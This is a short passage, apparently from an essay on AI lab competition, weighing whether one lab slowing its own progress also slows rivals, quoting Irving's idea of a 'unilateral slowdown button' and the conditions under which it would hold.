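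How much of a lead a lab gives up by holding back also depends on how much its progress speeds up its rivals. Irving says each lab has "a unilateral slowdown button that slows down all the other labs". That could be true if rivals learn from the leader's releases, train on its models' outputs or hurry because it does. If rivals neither copy a lab nor race to keep up with it, pausing would mostly put that lab behind.
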